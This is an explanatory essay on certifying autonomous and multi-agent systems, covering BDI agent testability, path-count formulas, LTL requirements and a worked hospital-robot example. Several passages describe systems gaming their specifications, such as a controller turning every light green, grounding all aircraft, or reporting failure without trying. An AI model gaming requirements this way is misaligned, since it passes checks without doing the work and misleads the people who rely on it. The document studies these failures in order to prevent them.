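# Certifying intentional and multi-agent systems: how to verify machines that choose their own goals and plans

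## What certification is, and what an intentional system is

Certification is a decision by an independent body, based on evidence, that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use. For example, aviation regulators certify aircraft. Engineers define the stated use by its operating conditions, which are the environments, tasks and users the decision covers. A robot's certificate for use in hospital corridors doesn't cover its use in the car park. The developer often presents the evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that the system has a stated property in its operating conditions.

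Autonomous systems are harder to certify. *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines them as systems that can make their own decisions and act on them without human supervision or control. The certifier therefore has to judge how the machine will make decisions, as well as how well it carries out instructions. The paper also describes certification as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one, so a certificate records somebody's decision, which can be wrong.

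NASA's *IV&V Services Overview*, which describes its independent verification and validation programme, distinguishes three kinds of independence: technical (the reviewers form their own judgement of the product), managerial (a separate organisation chooses what to examine and how) and financial (the developer does not control the budget).

Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements. The international standard wording, reproduced in SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, requires "objective evidence". Validation checks that the written requirements are the ones people need. Many engineers use "validation" more broadly, to include trying the finished product with representative users in a representative setting. INCOSE, the systems engineers' professional body, notes that the US aviation regulator's 2006 manual uses the narrow sense, which helps separate faults in the requirements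 from faults in the product.

A Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993 had only the first kind of fault. The aircraft had ground spoilers, panels that destroy the wing's lift, and thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards. Both are dangerous in flight, so the software had to keep them locked until the aircraft was on the ground, and the designers had to define "on the ground" as a condition a computer could test. According to an analysis hosted by the University of Bielefeld, the test required either both main wheels on the ground, or one main wheel on the ground and turning at a speed equivalent to at least 72 knots. The pilots landed one wheel first, in a crosswind, on a runway under 3 mm of water. According to the university's copy of the accident report, the right wheel touched down 770 metres past the runway threshold and the left wheel nine seconds later, at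 1,525 metres. The software released the spoilers and reversers only then, when the aircraft was still moving at 154 knots. The aircraft ran off the runway, and one crew member and one passenger died.

On these facts, the logic passes verification because it did what the rule required. It fails validation because the pilots needed to brake an aircraft that had touched down on one wheel in standing water, which did not qualify as being on the ground under the rule. More tests against the same rule would also have passed. The regulator had also missed the gap when it certified the A320.

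A system is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on for a given use. The braking logic was trustworthy on a dry runway but not at Warsaw that day. Trust is a state of mind in the people who use the system, and it can be greater or less than the system deserves. People trust machines that do not deserve it, and they rely daily on online services whose privacy terms they distrust.

### Intentional systems

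*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), a philosophical paper, defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett's example is a chess computer. An opponent could try to predict its moves by tracing electricity through the circuits (the physical stance) or by working through the program (the design stance), but even in 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. The opponent does better with the intentional stance, which means working out the most rational move for a player with the machine's information and the goal of winning. Dennett stated explicitly that calling the computer an intentional system does not imply that it really has beliefs, and that one could call them "information complexes" instead and make the same predictions.

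Prediction from the intentional stance assumes that the machine is well designed, and Dennett concedes that it fails where the design has a weakness. A certifier is looking for those weaknesses. So although the stance is a good way to play against the machine, it is a poor way to approve it unless the program also contains the beliefs and goals for the certifier to examine.

The term "intentional system" thus covers two situations: beliefs, goals and plans may produce the behaviour, or they may only describe it usefully. Nor is the description always worth the trouble. One could ascribe to a thermostat the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, but, as Fisher and colleagues point out, its behaviour is so simple that nobody gains by it. They reserve the vocabulary for cases where a certifier needs to know why a system acted. Their example is a car that breaks the speed limit. It may hold a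 false belief about the limit, or it may have selected speeding as the only way to avoid a crash. The speedometer reading is the same, but one case points to a bad map or sensor and the other to a rule about when to override the law. (German law at the time, they add, did not permit speeding even to save a life.)

### How a BDI agent runs

In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, the beliefs and goals are items in the program. The name goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act on plans. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes beliefs as the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which is probably incomplete and possibly wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. Saying that such an agent "believes" a train is coming means that its data store contains an entry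 to that effect, which an inspector can print out.

Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, reduce working BDI implementations to beliefs, events and plans, and treat a new goal as a kind of event. A developer writes each plan in three parts. The event pattern names the events the plan handles, the context condition is a true-or-false test of whether the plan can be used, and the body is a sequence of steps, each an action or a further event. Together, the plans make up the plan library.

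Their example is an agent with the goal of going home and three plans for getting there. The train plan applies when a train is due soon, and its steps are to walk to the station, check that the train is on time, catch it, and walk home. The bicycle plan applies when it is not raining and the agent has a bicycle. The bus plan always applies. The interpreter, the program that runs the agent, works as follows.

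1. An event arrives, either from outside or from a step in a plan that is already running.
2. The interpreter finds the relevant plans, meaning those in the library whose event pattern matches the event.
3. It tests the context condition of each relevant plan and keeps the plans whose condition holds. These are the applicable plans. If there are none, the event fails, and so does any plan that posted it.
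4. It selects one applicable plan and runs the body step by step. A step that posts a new goal starts the whole cycle again for that goal.
5. If a step fails, the plan fails. The interpreter returns to step 3 and leaves out the plans it has already tried. The goal fails only when no untried plan applies.

When a plan fails, many BDI platforms try another plan for the same goal, which is known as failure handling. This makes the agents robust, but it also increases the number of possible behaviours well beyond what Winikoff and Cranefield had expected. Some agent languages handle failure differently. Jason posts a failure event and leaves the programmer to write a plan for it, while 2APL lets the programmer write rules that turn a failed plan into a different one.

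Suppose the agent walks to the station and finds the trains delayed, so the train plan fails. It is raining, so the bicycle plan does not apply, and the interpreter selects the bus plan. The bus drivers are on strike. By now the rain has stopped, and because the interpreter checks the conditions again each time, the bicycle plan has become applicable. But the agent's earlier actions have not been undone. It is standing at a bus stop, and the condition "have bicycle" may well be true of a bicycle it left at the office. An inspector could find that flaw by reading the three plans, without running the agent.

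### Success and correctness

A run of a BDI agent is successful if the agent achieves its goal, and correct if its behaviour conforms to a specification. Winikoff and Cranefield insist that these are independent, and they give an example of each mismatch. A traffic controller may achieve its goal by turning every light at an intersection green, which makes the run successful but the behaviour incorrect. Another controller may have the goal of routing cars between two points when an accident has blocked the key bridge between them. It is rational for that controller to fail, so its failure is correct.

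The agent's interpreter records only whether each goal succeeded, returning "true" or "false". It can return "true" for every goal even when cars have crashed at the intersection. To judge whether the agent behaved correctly, someone must first have written down the rule that conflicting lights are never green together. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens always, eventually or until something else happens, is the usual notation for such rules.

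Researchers who work on agents built from language models have needed much the same distinction. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, adopt a measure called the safe success rate:

safe success rate = (tasks that the agent completes correctly with a plan that satisfies the safety property) ÷ (all tasks)

"Completes correctly" here is close to what Winikoff and Cranefield call success, and the safety property is part of what they call correctness. The all-green intersection rightly gets no credit on this measure. The blocked bridge gets none either, unless whoever sets the tasks counts a justified failure as a completion.

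### Agents built on language models

In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the next action, usually by calling a software tool such as a search, a payment or a motor command. Dantas and colleagues define the plan of such an agent as a finite sequence of actions from its tool set, which the model generates from the task description and the history of observations. The developer of a BDI agent writes its plans before it runs, but a language model generates a new plan during each run, so the developer has no plan library to hand over. The goal is typically a sentence in the prompt. Anything that functions as a belief is somewhere in the text of the history or in the numerical state of the network, with no separate entry to look up. The model may also write out a plan in words, but its next action need not follow that plan unless the developer adds a mechanism to enforce it.

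Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, call the intentionality of these systems implicit, meaning that observers infer it from behaviour. They give the example of an agent that books travel to a conference. The first time, it books flights that cover the whole event. The next time, it books the return for the morning of the last day because that flight is on sale. They grant that better prompting would fix this, and that a forgetful user of a traditional agent would get bad results too. But they worry that good results in the past don't guarantee a good result next time. In a BDI agent, the inspector could at least look for the plan that permits the early flight.

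The drawback of a BDI agent is that somebody has to enter all its knowledge by hand, so it will encounter situations for which it has no plan. A language model nearly always produces something, which Dignum and Dignum see as having both advantages and disadvantages. An agent that stops and asks delays its user briefly, but an unwanted action may go unnoticed until other agents have built on it, and then somebody has to undo all of that work. Their argument is persuasive for tasks with a fixed goal, but weaker when the agent is needed because nobody can list the situations in advance.

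The survey *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) leaves open whether a language model can have beliefs and desires or only simulate them. By Dennett's definition, the model is an intentional system either way if ascribing goals to it helps people predict what it does. That label doesn't help the certifier, because a description in terms of goals may be accurate without corresponding to any part of the code.

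Several designs restore some of the structure. In NatBDI, which the same survey describes, developers write a plan library in a restricted form of English, and a trained model judges whether the agent's beliefs entail a plan's context condition. An inspector can read the library, but a neural network now decides which plans apply. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends letting the model draft plans while the surrounding architecture decides, by explicit rules, which to adopt and when to reconsider them. *Soteria* (2026) presents a stricter scheme, in which the model must write its plan as an explicit set of states and guarded transitions, and an automated prover checks the plan against written policies before the agent calls any tool. While the agent runs, a runtime monitor (software that reports or blocks behaviour that breaks a rule) stops violations. The guarantee depends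 on accurate descriptions of what each tool does, people still have to check the formal policies by hand, and the prover does not always finish. Even when all of this works, the certifier has a new plan to assess for every task, rather than the one library a BDI developer would supply.

### Two robots and one corridor

In this invented example, two delivery robots, A and B, work on one floor of a hospital. The corridor between the pharmacy and the ward is wide enough for only one robot, but has one small bay halfway along where a robot can pull aside. Each end of the corridor has a charger and a service lift, and the lifts give a longer route through the basement. The robots form a multi-agent system, meaning two or more agents whose choices affect one another. Both robots have the same three goals and two plans for each goal.

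| Goal, and the event that raises it | Plan | Context condition | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver: a member of staff loads the robot | Corridor | Believes the corridor is clear | Drive through the corridor, hand over the load |
| | Basement | Believes both lifts are working | Take the lift down, cross the basement, take the lift up, hand over the load |
| Recharge: battery falls below 20% | Near charger | Believes the charger at this end is free | Drive to it, dock, charge |
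| | Far charger | Believes the far charger is free and the corridor is clear | Drive through the corridor, dock, charge |
| Give way: sensors detect the other robot in or entering the corridor | Wait | Is outside the corridor | Stop at the entrance until the other robot has left |
| | Bay | Is inside the corridor and believes the bay is free | Pull into the bay until the other robot has passed |

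Robot A behaves incorrectly if it forces its way past a patient on crutches, even if it then reaches the ward and makes its delivery. It behaves correctly if it stops at a closed fire door, finds the lifts out of service and reports that it cannot deliver.

If the robots are BDI agents, a certifier can find a gap in the give-way plans by reading them, without running a robot. Both robots may enter the corridor at the same moment from opposite ends, each believing it is clear. If a porter has left a linen trolley in the bay, neither plan applies to either robot, so the goal fails for both and they stand facing each other. When a plan library is too large for a person to check by reading, the certifier can use model checking, which automatically explores every reachable state of a model or program to see whether a property always holds. The library cannot show whether the robots' beliefs are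 true. Fisher, Dennis and Webster make the general point that such methods verify the agent's choices but not the real-world outcomes. Even if Robot A is proved never to enter a corridor it believes to be occupied, it can still enter an occupied one if its sensor misses Robot B.

Now suppose that a language model drives each robot. The three goals are sentences in a prompt, and the driving commands are tools. The certifier can read the prompt and check which tools the robot has. A robot with no command for opening fire doors will not open one that way. The certifier can also read logs of past runs and stage as many new ones as time allows, but has no table of plans to check for a missing one. With the trolley in the bay, the model may choose a plan that no developer wrote, such as reversing Robot A all the way back to the pharmacy, and that may be what the hospital would want. It may also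 reverse without checking who is behind it, so the certifier has to find out how often it does each.

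## Why changeable goals and plans make testing insufficient

Testing means running a system on chosen cases and comparing what it does with its specification. No finite set of tests covers everything, so engineers adopt a coverage criterion, a rule for deciding when they have tested enough. All-paths coverage, a strict criterion, requires at least one test for every complete route through the program. A program with a single if-statement therefore needs two tests, one where the condition is true and one where it is false.

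Winikoff and Cranefield used this criterion to work out how many tests a BDI agent needs. They chose a strict criterion because an agent's history matters, as it did for the agent stranded at the bus stop with its bicycle at the office.

### Counting the paths

The count treats the agent's plan library as a tree in which each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it, and each plan branches into the subgoals it posts. A goal succeeds if any one of its plans succeeds, but a plan succeeds only if all of its steps do. A path records which actions the agent tried in one complete run, in what order, and which failed.

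To get a formula, Winikoff and Cranefield assume a regular tree. Every goal has j applicable plans. Every plan has k subgoals, with ℓ actions before, between and after them, except that the plans at the bottom have ℓ actions and no subgoals. The depth d is the number of layers of goals, starting from the bottom. Let S be the number of successful paths and F the number of failed ones. With failure handling, the recurrences are:

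- S(plan, 0) = 1 and F(plan, 0) = ℓ
- S(goal, d) = the sum, for i from 1 to j, of [j! ÷ (j − i)!] × F(plan, d−1)^(i−1) × S(plan, d−1)
- F(goal, d) = j! × F(plan, d−1)^j
- S(plan, d) = S(goal, d)^k
- F(plan, d) = ℓ + [F(goal, d) + ℓ × S(goal, d)] × [1 + S(goal, d) + … + S(goal, d)^(k−1)]

In the formula for S(goal, d), i is the number of plans the agent tries. Only the last of these succeeds, and the factorials count the possible orders. Without failure handling, the agent tries only one plan, and the goal succeeds if that plan succeeds and fails if it fails, so S(goal, d) = j × S(plan, d−1) and F(goal, d) = j × F(plan, d−1).

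The paths can be counted by hand in a small tree with two plans per goal, two subgoals per plan, a depth of two and one action at each place. Each lowest-level goal has two plans, X and Y, of one action each. The agent can succeed with X, succeed with Y, fail with X and then succeed with Y, or fail with Y and then succeed with X, which makes four successful paths. The goal fails only if both plans fail, in either order, which makes two failed paths.

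A top-level plan has five steps: action, subgoal, action, subgoal, action. Each subgoal can succeed in 4 ways and fail in 2. The plan can therefore succeed in 4 × 4 = 16 ways. It can fail at any step, and counting all the ways of reaching each step gives 1 + 2 + 4 + (4 × 2) + (4 × 4) = 31 ways to fail.

The top goal has two such plans. The agent can succeed with the first plan it picks in 2 × 16 = 32 ways, and with the other plan after the first fails in 2 × 31 × 16 = 992 ways, for a total of 1,024 ways to succeed. Both plans can fail in 2 × 31 × 31 = 1,922 ways.

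| Part of the tree | Without failure handling: successful, failed | With failure handling: successful, failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-level plan | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Lowest-level goal | 2, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Top-level plan | 4, 13 | 16, 31 |
| Top goal | 8, 26 | 1,024, 1,922 |

One more layer of goals gives a tree with 21 goals and 62 actions. Failure handling increases its number of successful paths from 128 to 6,332,669,231,104, and the tree then also has about 18 trillion failed paths. Testing just the successful paths would take about 200,000 years at one test per second.

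Developers can also change the plan library after testing. If they add a third plan of the same shape to the top goal of the small tree, the recurrences give 95,280 successful paths instead of 1,024. All 1,922 runs that failed before now continue to the third plan, so those test results no longer describe the agent. If the agent did not keep track of the plans it had tried, it could pick the same failing plan over and over, and the number of paths would be infinite.

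### Reliability and testability

Winikoff and Cranefield measured the gain in reliability by calculating how often the top goal fails if each action has a 5% chance of failing. They used trees with three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and one action at each place.

| Depth | Goal fails without failure handling | Goal fails with failure handling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.64% |
| 3 | 72% | 0.81% |
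| 4 | 98% | 0.86% |

At depth four, an agent without failure handling needs 79 actions to succeed in a row. If each action has a 95% chance of success, the agent's chance of achieving its goal is 0.95^79, or less than 2%. With failure handling, each top-level plan still fails about 20.5% of the time, but the goal fails only if all three plans fail, which has a probability of 0.205³, or about 0.86%. Failure handling makes the agent reliable, but it also multiplies the behaviours that a tester has to cover.

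The remaining failures are hard to find by testing. In the small tree above, all 80 paths with at most one failed action succeed, so a tester who introduces one fault at a time will never see the goal fail.

The 0.86% figure is also optimistic because it assumes that the agent always has an applicable plan left to try. If there is a 5% chance at each attempt that no plan applies, the failure rate at depth four rises to 16.5%. The calculation also assumes that actions fail independently. In the hospital, a power cut could disable both lifts and both chargers, and switching plans would not help much.

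### How much depends on the regular tree

Winikoff and Cranefield call their uniformity assumptions "clearly unrealistic", and the totals are very sensitive to them. The recurrences still work when j differs between layers. If each of the 16 lowest-level goals in the depth-three tree has one plan instead of two, they give 232,704 successful paths rather than 6.33 trillion. Failure handling still accounts for most of these paths, since without it the reduced tree has only 8.

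Assuming that every plan is applicable can also make the count too high. In the hospital example, the Wait plan applies only outside the corridor and the Bay plan only inside it, so the robot never has to choose between them. Winikoff and Cranefield count every order in which plans could be tried because conditions can change between attempts. For example, a robot that tries to stop at the entrance but rolls too far ends up in the corridor, where the Bay plan applies.

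Other simplifications make the count too low. The recurrences assume that an agent pursues its subgoals one after another, but two ten-step sequences that run in parallel can interleave in 184,756 ways. The same is true of two robots that act at the same time without waiting for each other. Assuming that actions rarely fail still leaves too many paths to test. A tree with three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and depth three has about 10¹⁰⁷ successful paths. If at most a tenth of the actions in a run fail, about 10⁴⁸ remain.

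To check their model against real software, Winikoff and Cranefield built two small trees in JACK, an industrial BDI platform, and made JACK go through every possible choice. The trees produced 6 and 162 paths respectively, exactly as the model predicted.

Winikoff and Cranefield also counted the paths through a real goal-plan tree, from a prototype that Daimler built for managing business processes. The tree has 57 goals and an irregular shape, with alternative plans only at the bottom. It has 294,912 successful paths without failure handling. Adding failure handling raises the number to about 966 billion if each plan contains one action, and about 3 × 10²⁰ if each contains four. One tree is weak evidence about industrial agents in general, and they worked from its published diagram without access to the running system. But Daimler's developers had themselves reported that it was hard to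 write context conditions that gave the right behaviour in all ten of their test scenarios.

### Ordinary programs and branch coverage

Procedural programs without loops have far fewer paths than an agent of comparable size. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated the maximum number of paths for programs of a given size made of statements, sequences and if-statements. With 62 statements, the maximum is about 7 billion, roughly 900 times fewer than the successful paths of the agent with 62 actions. Most programs fall well below the maximum. Among the 8,448 possible programs with seven statements, the maximum is 12 paths and the average is 4.4.

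All-paths coverage can also be out of reach for ordinary software, since nobody can run 7 billion tests. Engineers usually settle for a weaker criterion, such as branch coverage (also called all-edges coverage), which requires the tests to take every branch at every decision point at least once, in any combination. In *How Testable are BDI Agents?*, Winikoff (2016) calculated that the BDI agent with 62 actions and trillions of paths needs 78 tests to meet this criterion.

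The number is so much smaller because one run can cover many branches. If an agent does one thing and then another, every test in which the first part succeeds also tests the second. The pair therefore needs the tests in which the first part fails, plus either the tests in which it succeeds or the tests that the second part needs, whichever number is larger. All-paths coverage requires testing each way the first part can succeed with every outcome of the second.

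The figure of 78, like the path count, assumes that all plans are applicable. A longer version of the study, which Baldoni, Müller and colleagues (2016) included in the workshop notes *Engineering Multi-Agent Systems*, also covers goals that fail because no context condition holds, which raises the number to 141.

Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, made the comparison with procedural programs fairer by adding exception handlers, code that runs when something goes wrong. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that 1% of the statements are exception handlers, the top of the range that earlier studies found in real programs.

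| Plans per goal, subgoals per plan, depth | Actions or statements | Agent: successful paths | Agent: tests for branch coverage (all plans applicable / plans may not apply) | Procedural program: most tests for branch coverage | Same, with exception handlers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 62 | 6.3 × 10¹² | 78 / 141 | 62 | 122 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 363 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 2,961 / 6,391 | 363 | 1,801 |
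| 2, 3, 4 | 776 | 1.8 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 808 / 1,585 | 776 | 6,940 |
| 3, 4, 3 | 627 | 3.1 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 4,767 / 10,777 | 627 | 4,362 |

Winikoff concludes that agents are mostly still harder to test, since they need more tests in three of the four cases. He uses the higher figure for the agents, and with the lower figure they need more tests in only two cases. The agents with three plans per goal are harder to test on either figure, so under branch coverage the conclusion depends on how many alternative plans the developer provides for each goal. Under all-paths coverage, the agents remain harder to test even when the procedural program has an unrealistically large number of exception handlers.

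### What branch coverage misses

Engineers generally regard branch coverage as a minimum, and it is a weak test of systems whose history affects their behaviour. Suppose Robot A must deliver a load from the pharmacy to the ward, using the Corridor and Basement plans from the hospital example. If both plans are applicable, this one goal has 24 paths, but 11 tests are enough to take every branch.

The 11 tests can leave out this run. Robot A drives through the corridor to the ward, but nobody is there to take the load, so the hand-over fails and the Corridor plan fails with it. Both lifts are working, so the robot tries the Basement plan. It takes the lift down, crosses the basement and takes the lift up, which brings it back to the pharmacy. If someone there takes the load, the interpreter records a successful delivery.

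One of the 11 tests might combine the failed hand-over with a broken lift, and another might combine a blocked corridor with a trouble-free trip through the basement. Together they take all the branches involved, but the robot never makes the trouble-free trip from the wrong end. All-paths coverage would require that run, but it would still ignore data values. For example, a one-line program that squares a number has a single path, however many numbers someone might enter.

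In the longer version of his 2016 study, Winikoff treats all-paths coverage as a pessimistic standard and branch coverage as an optimistic one. He leaves open whether testing a whole BDI agent is feasible. Branch coverage is practical for a certifier and worth requiring, because it would expose a plan that never works. But a system that passes may still fail when one plan follows another.

Testing each subgoal separately would also reduce the number of tests, but Winikoff and Cranefield object that a tester can't easily cover all the situations in which the agent might attempt the subgoal. For example, the Basement plan would pass every test that starts at the pharmacy. Winikoff and Cranefield also considered keeping the trees small or removing failure handling, but either change would sacrifice the flexibility and robustness that are the reason for using a BDI agent. A certifier who only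 wants to estimate how often the agent fails can run a random sample, whose size does not depend on the number of paths, but this would not rule out a rare and dangerous path.

Winikoff and Cranefield recommend adding other kinds of evidence, such as formal proof, although in 2014 they thought proof methods were not ready for industrial-sized agents. They also compare the agent to a pilot or a surgeon. Nobody can test a pilot in every situation either, so airlines add precautions such as a co-pilot.

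### Other differences from conventional software

Each test of an agent takes more work to set up because the agent chooses its plans while it runs. An engineer can test a conventional program by setting the starting conditions and letting it run. A test of an agent also has to specify what the agent's surroundings do during the run, as Winikoff explains in the version edited by Baldoni and colleagues. To reproduce the misdirected delivery, the tester has to make the hand-over fail at the ward and keep both lifts working afterwards.

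The requirements may also refer to goals. A robot waiting in the bay is behaving correctly if it is giving way, but not if it has an urgent delivery and the corridor is empty, so a tester needs a record of its goals as well as its position. Sifakis and Harel (2022) add in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* that an autonomous system's goals can change during a run and conflict with one another, so the record must show which goals it had at each moment.

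Nobody can list everything the environment might do. Sifakis and Harel argue that traditional risk analysis relies on designers to identify all the causes of danger in advance, which is unrealistic for autonomous systems. Coverage criteria are similarly limited because they need a model of what the tests should cover. Sifakis and Harel still consider simulation and testing, though insufficient, the only feasible way to assess a whole autonomous system, because the models that other methods would need do not exist.

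All of these differences also apply to language-model agents, which write new plans during each run and have no separate record of their goals. The path counts do not carry over, because the recurrences require the number of plans per goal, the number of subgoals per plan and the depth of the tree, and a language-model agent has no plan library from which to read them. Counting possible sequences of commands instead is a poor guide to how much testing a robot needs, because the count includes many sequences that the model would almost never produce and leaves out details such as where the robot drives. For example, a robot with five commands and a limit of 20 steps has 5²⁰ possible sequences of full length, or about 95 trillion.

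Branch coverage is easy to achieve for such an agent, but means little. The code around the model may only call the model, run the command it outputs and repeat until the task is finished, so a handful of tests would take every branch. The important choices happen inside the neural network, and no branch in the code corresponds to choosing the basement over the corridor. Sifakis and Harel say that no rigorous validation techniques exist for vehicles that rely on machine learning from sensors to steering.

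These failure rates apply only partly to language models. A chain of 79 steps, each with an independent 5% chance of failing, fails 98% of the time without recovery, whatever kind of system chooses the steps. The 0.86% figure depends on three separate plans that fail independently, but a language model that tries again after an error may write much the same plan as before.

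## Writing requirements that can be checked

Tests, formal proofs and runtime monitors all compare a system with a written requirement, so a mistake in the requirement undermines all three. Many of the requirements for autonomous systems have never been written down. Fisher and colleagues point out that when a person flies the aircraft or drives the train, designers assume that this person will behave professionally and do not spell out what that means. No rule requires pilots to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because any pilot would notice if one came off, but software that replaces the pilot needs that requirement in writing.

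### From operating conditions to written rules

Writing requirements starts with the operating conditions, because they determine which requirements the system needs. An autopilot that runs only at cruising altitude needs no requirements about landing, although a human pilot must master landing to get a licence. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, observe that most self-driving systems being considered for deployment depend on careful limits on operating conditions, which make it feasible to specify how the car should behave.

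For the two hospital robots, the operating conditions would name the floor, corridor, lifts, working hours, and the people and objects the robots will meet. They should also state the workload, because otherwise a system could meet its safety requirements by doing no work. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an air traffic control system that keeps the airspace free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft. A regulator can rule this out by stating how much traffic the system must handle and how long a flight may wait. Similarly, a delivery robot could avoid hitting patients by never leaving its charger, so the hospital might specify 40 deliveries a day, each within 30 minutes.

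The next step is to list the hazards, such as hitting a patient, blocking the corridor during a fire or giving medicine to the wrong person. This produces requirements about what must never happen, which people tend to leave out because they seem obvious. For example, Fisher and colleagues say a radiotherapy machine should never deliver radiation unless hospital staff have activated it. The list is worth making even though it will never be complete and the hazards may change during the system's life.

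Fisher and colleagues suggest finding the remaining rules by looking at how society licenses the people who do the job now. The licence shows what an assessor considers important, but its tests may not work for software. A written exam works for people because their memory is limited, so they have to reason, whereas a program could store every answer without being able to apply any of them. The assessor would have to test the program in scenarios instead. The assessor can also drop some parts of a human assessment, such as checking whether the candidate is impulsive or has a big ego.

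The developer also has to write down the abilities that nobody tests in people because everyone has them, the relevant laws and their justified exceptions, and what the equipment's designers assumed about its users. For example, a hospital porter's training might cover infection control and fire procedures, but it probably wouldn't mention that a trolley shouldn't be left across a doorway. Similarly, the designers of the lift buttons assumed that porters have fingers to press them.

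The developer can then sort the rules by how binding they are. A hard limit, such as never pushing past a patient, has no exceptions. An ordinary rule, such as waiting for the other robot to leave the corridor, applies unless something more important overrides it. Principles settle conflicts between rules, for example by putting people's safety before delivery times. It makes sense to translate the rules into a formal language only after this sorting, and some of the principles may have to stay in English.

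### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system's decisions into three layers, which need different kinds of evidence. One of their case studies is an unmanned aircraft.

| Layer | What belongs in it | In the unmanned aircraft | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Fast responses to the surroundings through feedback control | The autopilot | Mathematical proofs of stability, simulation, trials |
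| Rules | Explicit rules for normal situations | The "rules of the air" that pilots must know | Model checking and other formal proofs, runtime monitoring, tests |
| Principles | Priorities for situations that the rules do not cover, or in which obeying them would do harm | "Airmanship", a pilot's ability to cope with the unexpected | Proof that the system follows a stated ranking, test scenarios |

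The layers do not correspond to the three degrees to which a requirement can be binding. For example, the requirement that a robot stop automatically when its bumper touches something is a hard limit, but it belongs in the reactions layer.

For the aircraft's reactions layer, the developer would have to show that the autopilot copes with a wide range of realistic flight scenarios. For the rules layer, researchers had already verified an unmanned aircraft's high-level decision-making agent against a subset of the rules of the air. Fisher and colleagues consider this necessary but not sufficient, because human pilots can also handle situations that no rule anticipates. For the principles layer, they cite only an initial attempt, in which the agent used a simple ethical ranking of outcomes when no rule applied.

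The principles layer is the hardest to formalise. Suppose an aircraft is about to crash and has a rule against crossing a geofence, a virtual boundary, around an unpopulated area. Fisher and colleagues say that it should warn air traffic control and cross the boundary rather than obey the rule and crash where people live. Engineers can easily rank harm to people as worse than damage to property, and damage to property as worse than crossing the boundary. They can then prove that the aircraft always chooses the least bad outcome on its list, but not that the list is complete, that the ranking is right or that the area inside the geofence is empty. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing a principles layer.

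### The robots' rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), the most common temporal logic for this purpose, treats a run of a system as an endless sequence of moments. At each moment, every basic statement, such as "Robot A is in the corridor", is either true or false. The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". Four operators deal with time:

- G p: p is true now and at every later moment.
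- F p: p is true now or at some later moment.
- X p: p is true at the next moment.
- p U q: p stays true until q becomes true, and q does become true.

Let inA mean that Robot A is in the corridor, loadedA mean that it has just received a load, and deliveredA mean that it is handing that load over.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| The robots are never both in the corridor | G ¬(inA ∧ inB) |
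| Robot A eventually completes every delivery | G (loadedA → F deliveredA) |
| If Robot A believes a patient is in the way, it stops | G (believesA(patient) → X stoppedA) |
| While Robot A is in the corridor, Robot B stays out until Robot A has left | G ((inA ∧ ¬inB) → (¬inB U ¬inA)) |

Writing the formulas raises questions that the English leaves open. The delivery rule has no deadline, so a robot that delivers a year later still satisfies it, and no finite observation could prove that the robot has broken it. A hospital would want a version of temporal logic that can express "within 30 minutes". Without the G at the front, the rule would apply only at the moment the system starts.

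In the patient rule, replacing X with F would allow the robot to hit the patient and stop afterwards. With X, the robot must stop by the next moment, so the developer has to decide how long a moment lasts. The last rule has a less obvious flaw, which is that the operator U requires Robot A to leave eventually. If Robot A breaks down permanently in the corridor, the rule is violated even though Robot B waited correctly.

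### Beliefs and the world

The patient rule above is about what the robot believes. A rule about the world would be G (patient → X stoppedA), where "patient" is true whenever a patient really is in the way. A robot can satisfy either rule and break the other. A robot without a camera might never believe that a patient is in the way, and would then satisfy the belief rule in every run, including runs where it hits someone.

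A further requirement, G (patient → believesA(patient)), connects the belief rule to the rule about the world. It requires the robot to believe that a patient is in the way whenever one is. If this requirement and the belief rule both hold, the rule about the world follows. In a BDI agent, the certifier can use the plan library to try to prove the belief rule. The connecting requirement depends on sensors and lighting, so the certifier has to measure how often it holds. False alarms, such as mistaking a coat stand for a patient, are safer than missed patients, but they delay the robot.

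A language-model agent has no separate store of beliefs, so the developer can write the rule in terms of what the system does record, such as the output of a person detector and the commands sent to the wheels.

### When reasonable requirements conflict

The patient rule and the delivery rule both seem reasonable, but they can conflict. If a patient sits down in the corridor and stays there while both lifts are out of service, Robot A can't complete its delivery without pushing past the patient.

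Software can check whether a set of requirements is consistent, meaning that at least one possible run satisfies them all. These two requirements would pass, because in many runs the patient moves. A robot has a harder task if it must satisfy them whatever its surroundings do. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. A program that tried to generate a controller from this requirement reported that none could exist. Its users had not stated that walls cannot move, so the program allowed for walls moving into the robot. Once they added that assumption, the program generated a controller.

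The hospital could likewise assume that every patient eventually moves out of the way, written G F ¬patient. The assumption then becomes one of the operating conditions, so the certificate does not cover a patient who has collapsed. Alternatively, the hospital could weaken the delivery rule to G (loadedA → F (deliveredA ∨ reportedA)), which lets the robot report that it cannot deliver. But a robot could then satisfy the rule by reporting failure every time without trying, so the rule must also allow these reports only when both routes are blocked.

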